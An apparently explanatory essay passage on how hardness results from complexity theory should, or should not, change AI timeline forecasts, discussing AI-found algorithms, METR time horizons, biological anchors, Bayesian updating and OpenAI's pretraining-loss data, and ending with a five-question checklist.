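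Earlier work had reduced both problems to computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. The full product has N² entries, so computing all of them takes at least N² steps. In the cases that matter, computing the selected entries individually takes even longer. Claude found a faster method that starts from a known algorithm for breaking the product into smaller and smaller products, then skips every branch not used to compute any selected entry. Many entries share the same branches, so the total number of steps falls below N².

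The two theorists had tried similar ideas with other algorithms and failed. After Claude found the method, they simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. Reductions that theorists had designed as evidence of hardness then produced faster algorithms for many other problems, such as comparing tree-shaped data. A reduction also works as an algorithm when its target problem turns out to be easier than expected.

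The practical effect is tiny. With a billion numbers, the textbook method for 3SUM takes 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The new method is faster by a factor of

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 ≈ 1.017,

which would save about six months, or less than 2%. It would be twice as fast only when n reached 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶. For shortest paths in a network of a million points, the gain is about 0.7%. These figures ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so at any practical size the textbook methods are still faster.

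The result also leaves some well-known conjectures alone. One is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method for satisfiability does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. (The refutation of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis disposed of it separately, because the strong version implies the ordinary one.)

The theorem itself should barely affect a timeline forecast, since no plausible route to human-level AI depends on whether shortest paths take n³ steps or n^2.9995. It matters much more that an AI model found the algorithm, because forecasters want to know when AI will be able to do experts' work, and experts had tried to solve this problem for decades. The same distinction applies to the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and to the lattice attacks.

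Mathematicians had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so hardly anyone was surprised that it was true, but the date of the proof was a surprise. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035.

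It is less clear what success in mathematics implies about other work. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including developing better AI. Williams thinks AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a program can reject a bad one within minutes. Gemini's nonexistent theorem did little harm because the researchers looked it up, but in many jobs a mistake like that could go unnoticed for months.

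### P versus NP

The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026. If P ≠ NP were proved, every theorem that assumes only this would hold unconditionally. Almost all theorists already believe that P ≠ NP, so a proof would affect forecasts mainly if AI found it.

In June, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he did not believe he would see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, whether by people or machines, and he held to this in December. Such a proof is difficult because it has to rule out every polynomial-time method, including methods that don't search for a solution. Fortnow gives the example of an imaginary method for deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. It computes a list of numbers from the whole network and compares two of them. Nobody expects this to work, but a proof has to exclude it along with infinitely many others.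 Theorists know of no general way to handle polynomial-time methods except by simulating them, and they have shown that simulation is not enough to settle the question.

Aaronson is much more hopeful. On 25 November, after a week in which AI produced several major results in complexity theory, he wrote on his blog that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

Part of Fortnow's case has weakened since June, when he described a huge chasm between the combinatorial conjecture that AI had just disproved and the Millennium problems. AI has now helped solve two of those problems. Ruling out every polynomial-time method is still difficult. AI systems have proved the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but it concerns computations built from addition and multiplication, so the proof did not have to rule out every way a program can manipulate individual bits.

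Fortnow also named some problems that should be far easier, such as proving that no method solves satisfiability in about n² steps, and predicted that people who tried them would fail too. An AI proof of one of these would be good evidence for Aaronson's view.

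## How a hardness result should change a forecast

Forecasters base AI timelines on measurements of what AI can do, estimates of computing power and research effort, and expert judgement. A hardness result matters to them only if it changes one of these. A proof that P ≠ NP would not directly change any obvious number in a timeline forecast.

### Where the dates come from

One common forecasting method is to extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR pays experts to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

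*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, models would be able to finish tasks that take a working year in mid-2028, since going from 40 hours to 2,000 takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

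Errors in the measured lengths have a fairly small effect on the forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A large systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months.

A bigger worry is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can usually score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, whose 2014 argument the protein-folding section describes, compares the extrapolations with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He reports that at 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the extrapolated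 and internal task lengths doubled at the same rate, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, and slower growth could make the delay far longer.

Other forecasters model AI research itself. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of the forecast with three inputs. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made the engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that the milestone would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to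 grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

Their fuller model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Small changes to the inputs can move its dates by a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the assumed doubling time of the time horizon was cut from 5.5 months to 4, and the required task length from three years to one.

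Expert surveys and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect people's probabilities directly. Respondents can consider evidence that no model covers, but it is often unclear what influenced their answers.

Recent forecasts differ partly because they are about different capabilities:

| Forecast | Capability | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, in METR's *Notes*, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
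| Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of non-physical tasks | about 40% by 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | probably 2027 |
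| The same update | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

### Putting a number on evolution's search

An older method tried to use biology to estimate how much computation it takes to produce a mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI system that would transform the economy, and then when someone could afford it. One anchor was the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The largest was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all nervous systems in the history of animal life. About 10²⁵ operations a second over roughly a billion years comes to some 10⁴¹ operations.

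The evolution anchor makes the argument from human existence usable in a forecast by estimating how much computation evolution used, about 10⁴¹ operations. Suppose developers can afford 10²⁷ operations today and ten times as many every two years. They could then afford to repeat evolution's search in 28 years, even if they found no better method. This forecast doesn't depend on whether the search for minds becomes exponentially harder as the minds get larger, because it concerns minds of one size, which evolution has already produced.

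The figure could still be too low, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' surroundings and because Earth may have been lucky. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, treats evolution as an upper limit on how hard the algorithms are to find. A commenter objected that evolution had an unimaginably vast amount of computing to work with. The post's author guessed that repeating the search might take planet-scale or even solar-system-scale supercomputers running for a few years, but nothing the size of a galaxy. That upper limit is loose, but an exponential growth rate alone provides no upper limit.

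Forecasters rely less on biological anchors because they can now measure AI systems doing the work in question. Cotra, who works at METR, uses time horizons. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By March, Cotra already thought this forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66.

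### Which inputs a theorem could change

A theorem could lower the probability that a method ever works. The 40% chance of AGI by 2050 in the expert survey is half of an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If a theorem convinced the experts that the chance of AGI this century was only 40%, their probability of AGI by 2050 would fall to 20%. The median arrival year, assuming AGI does arrive this century, would still be 2050.

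A theorem about how the computation a task needs grows with the task's length could change a forecast much more. If that computation grows as a power of length, steady exponential growth in effective compute makes the time horizon grow exponentially too. If it grows exponentially with length, each doubling of effective compute adds only a fixed number of hours. Suppose a 40-hour horizon reaches 80 hours after 3.6 months. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it passes 2,000 hours about 20 months after the start. If it instead gains 40 hours every 3.6 months, reaching 2,000 hours takes almost 15 years.

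So far the data favour doubling. METR found that for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked more closely at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that flat stretch, difficulty rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time. A faster rise for the longest tasks would have been a reason to take an exponential-cost theorem seriously. These data can't show whether difficulty rises sharply beyond the longest tasks tested, and a theorem might be the only warning that it does.

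A theorem could also limit one ability. The results on parity, for example, limit how well a system can predict certain functions from labelled examples alone. Whether such a limit changes the forecast date depends on how the milestone is defined. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, a system can fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and it is compared with people, who may have the same limit.

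Forecasters already sort other evidence by the input it bears on. After METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion in capabilities afterwards. The speed-up was evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra research labour from helping at all, but it did not rule out a shortage later.

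### Updating by Bayes' rule

Once a forecaster knows which input is at stake, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the odds are the probability that AI comes early divided by the probability that it comes late. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if AI comes early, divided by the probability of seeing it if AI comes late.

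Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Someone then publishes a proof that a general learning problem is NP-hard. If mathematicians would have found this proof whether or not human-level AI arrives by 2040, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1.5 and the forecast stays at 60%.

Suppose instead that the result is three times as likely if AI comes late. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, the odds fall to 0.5, and the forecast drops to 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

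People can give a theorem a probability because they don't know in advance whether it is true, even though its truth doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Some proofs are stronger evidence about AI than others. Blum and Rivest's proof that training a three-unit network is NP-hard had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because three-unit networks would have been hard to train in the worst case whether or not large networks went on to succeed. Anyone who cut a forecast from 60% to 33% in 1988 because of it would have made a mistake. A proof that the computation needed for long projects grows exponentially with their length, for projects like those people actually carry out, would deserve a ratio well below 1, because such a barrier would be a good reason for AI to come late.

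### Evidence already in the forecast

A result that everyone expected can't move a forecast far, however alarming it sounds. Suppose the forecaster was 95% sure that someone would prove the theorem. The 60% has to be an average of what the forecast would become with the proof and what it would become without it:

0.60 = 0.95 × (forecast with the proof) + 0.05 × (forecast without it).

Long before 2024, most theorists would have expected a sufficiently general learning problem to be intractable, so a proof that it is should lower a forecast only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of arriving by some date and is 95% sure that such a proof will be found. The 60% is a weighted average of the forecast with the proof and the forecast without it. The forecast without the proof can't exceed 100%, so the forecast with it can't be lower than 0.55/0.95, or about 58%.

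Forecasters can also count the same difficulty twice. Three theorems with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 each would lower a 60% forecast to about 5% if they were independent evidence. If all three rest on the same masked secrets or the same assumption, the second and third add very little. Similarly, a forecast extrapolated from a trend in AI performance already reflects any hardness that slowed AI systems during the period the data cover. To lower it again, forecasters need a reason to expect the difficulty to get worse.

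People have also used some complexity arguments to make predictions that AI has already contradicted. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, who argued that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Myhrvold's own examples of what computers had mastered were chess and Go, which the essay points out are hard in the same sense. Theorists have proved that the general versions of both games, on boards of any size, take exponential time in the worst case. The proofs are correct, but the inference from boards of every size to play on a normal board failed, and a forecaster should be less willing to trust that kind of inference in future. By the same reasoning, the successful predictions about parity are a reason to trust arguments that start from a stated distribution.

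### Direct evidence: OpenAI's pretraining loss

Measurements of actual AI systems avoid most of these difficulties. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, records how well the company's models predict text before any further training. It uses log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

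*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 published scores, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

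How far this break should move a forecast depends on its cause. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a break is twice as likely if AI comes early. The odds of early AI then double from 1.5 to 3, and the forecast rises from 60% to 75%. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then the results of two years of ordinary research arrived at once. If so, the break could have happened whether or not AI comes early, the likelihood ratio is closer to 1, and the steep decline may not last.

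There are also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and explained that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that in OpenAI's data, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of its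 four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models with public weights, capabilities at a fixed loss still rise about half as fast as at the frontier.

The loss record has faults, but it comes from the learning methods developers use, at the sizes they use, on text from real work. A worst-case theorem about learning provides none of that information. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic was also direct evidence, and it was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts in November. METR's figures implied that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of the Lifland group's model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If a rival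 model had given it a 40% chance, this observation would have shifted the odds between the two models more than tenfold.

### Questions to ask about a hardness result

Before changing a forecast because of a theorem, one can put five questions to it:

1. **Does it cover the inputs that AI will meet?** A worst-case theorem guarantees only that hard inputs exist. An average-case theorem applies if its distribution resembles human language, real projects or whatever else the forecast is about.
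2. **Does it use the same standard of success?** A proof that the best answer, or the shortest program, is hard to find leaves open whether a good answer or a longer program is easy to find.
3. **Does the difficulty appear at relevant sizes?** The theorem's growth rate has to come with constants, or with experiments that show where the trouble starts.
4. **How firm is the assumption?** Theorists are about as sure of P ≠ NP as they are of anything unproved, so doubts about it should rarely decide the matter. Narrower conjectures deserve less trust, since AI helped refute several in late 2026.
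5. **Does the milestone need this ability, by a route that the theorem covers?** *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours.

A theorem has to pass all five, so moderate doubts add up quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives each question an independent 50% chance of a favourable answer. The chance that the theorem applies is then 1 in 32. If it would cut the forecast from 60% to 20% when it applies, and make no difference otherwise, the new forecast is

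(1/32) × 20% + (31/32) × 60% ≈ 59%.

The answers are not actually independent, and further work can settle some of them. Measuring how closely human text resembles a theorem's hard distribution could change forecasts more than proving the theorem under a slightly weaker assumption.

### How much can complexity theory tell us about AI?

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI. It reasons that the theorems concern fully general methods as inputs grow without limit, whereas an agent meets particular instances, whose regularities it may be able to exploit, or it may avoid the problem altogether. The post adds that when people claim some ideal form of reasoning is intractable, they leave out a step that would make the claim relevant to what AI can do. The five questions are a way of asking for that step.

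However, the post goes too far. Theory correctly predicted that ordinary training would fail to find a hidden subset of 30 bits, and it pointed to a remedy, supplying the intermediate steps. An engineer can use both facts. The post even predicts that a superintelligence will fail to break some ciphers, and replies only that it could get what it wanted in another way.

Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay by Keith Adams, takes nearly the opposite view. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because, unlike hardness, it has no technical definition. A problem that is hard for every efficient method is also hard for a superintelligence. Adams suggests using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers do against attackers, and expects AI systems to run into naturally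 occurring hard problems as well.

The essay makes a good argument against assuming that a superintelligence could compute anything, and extrapolating a trend can't provide a comparable guarantee. But its examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and packing a bag, and computers routinely solve large instances of all three. To be a barrier to AI, a problem must be hard in typical instances. Cryptographers have candidates for such problems, but their hardness rests on unproved assumptions that AI systems are now testing.

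Adams also writes that hard problems limit people just as they would limit an AI, so the argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the date of human-level AI. It matters more for forecasts of what AI could do afterwards, because a plan that required breaking a sound cipher might fail however capable the system was.
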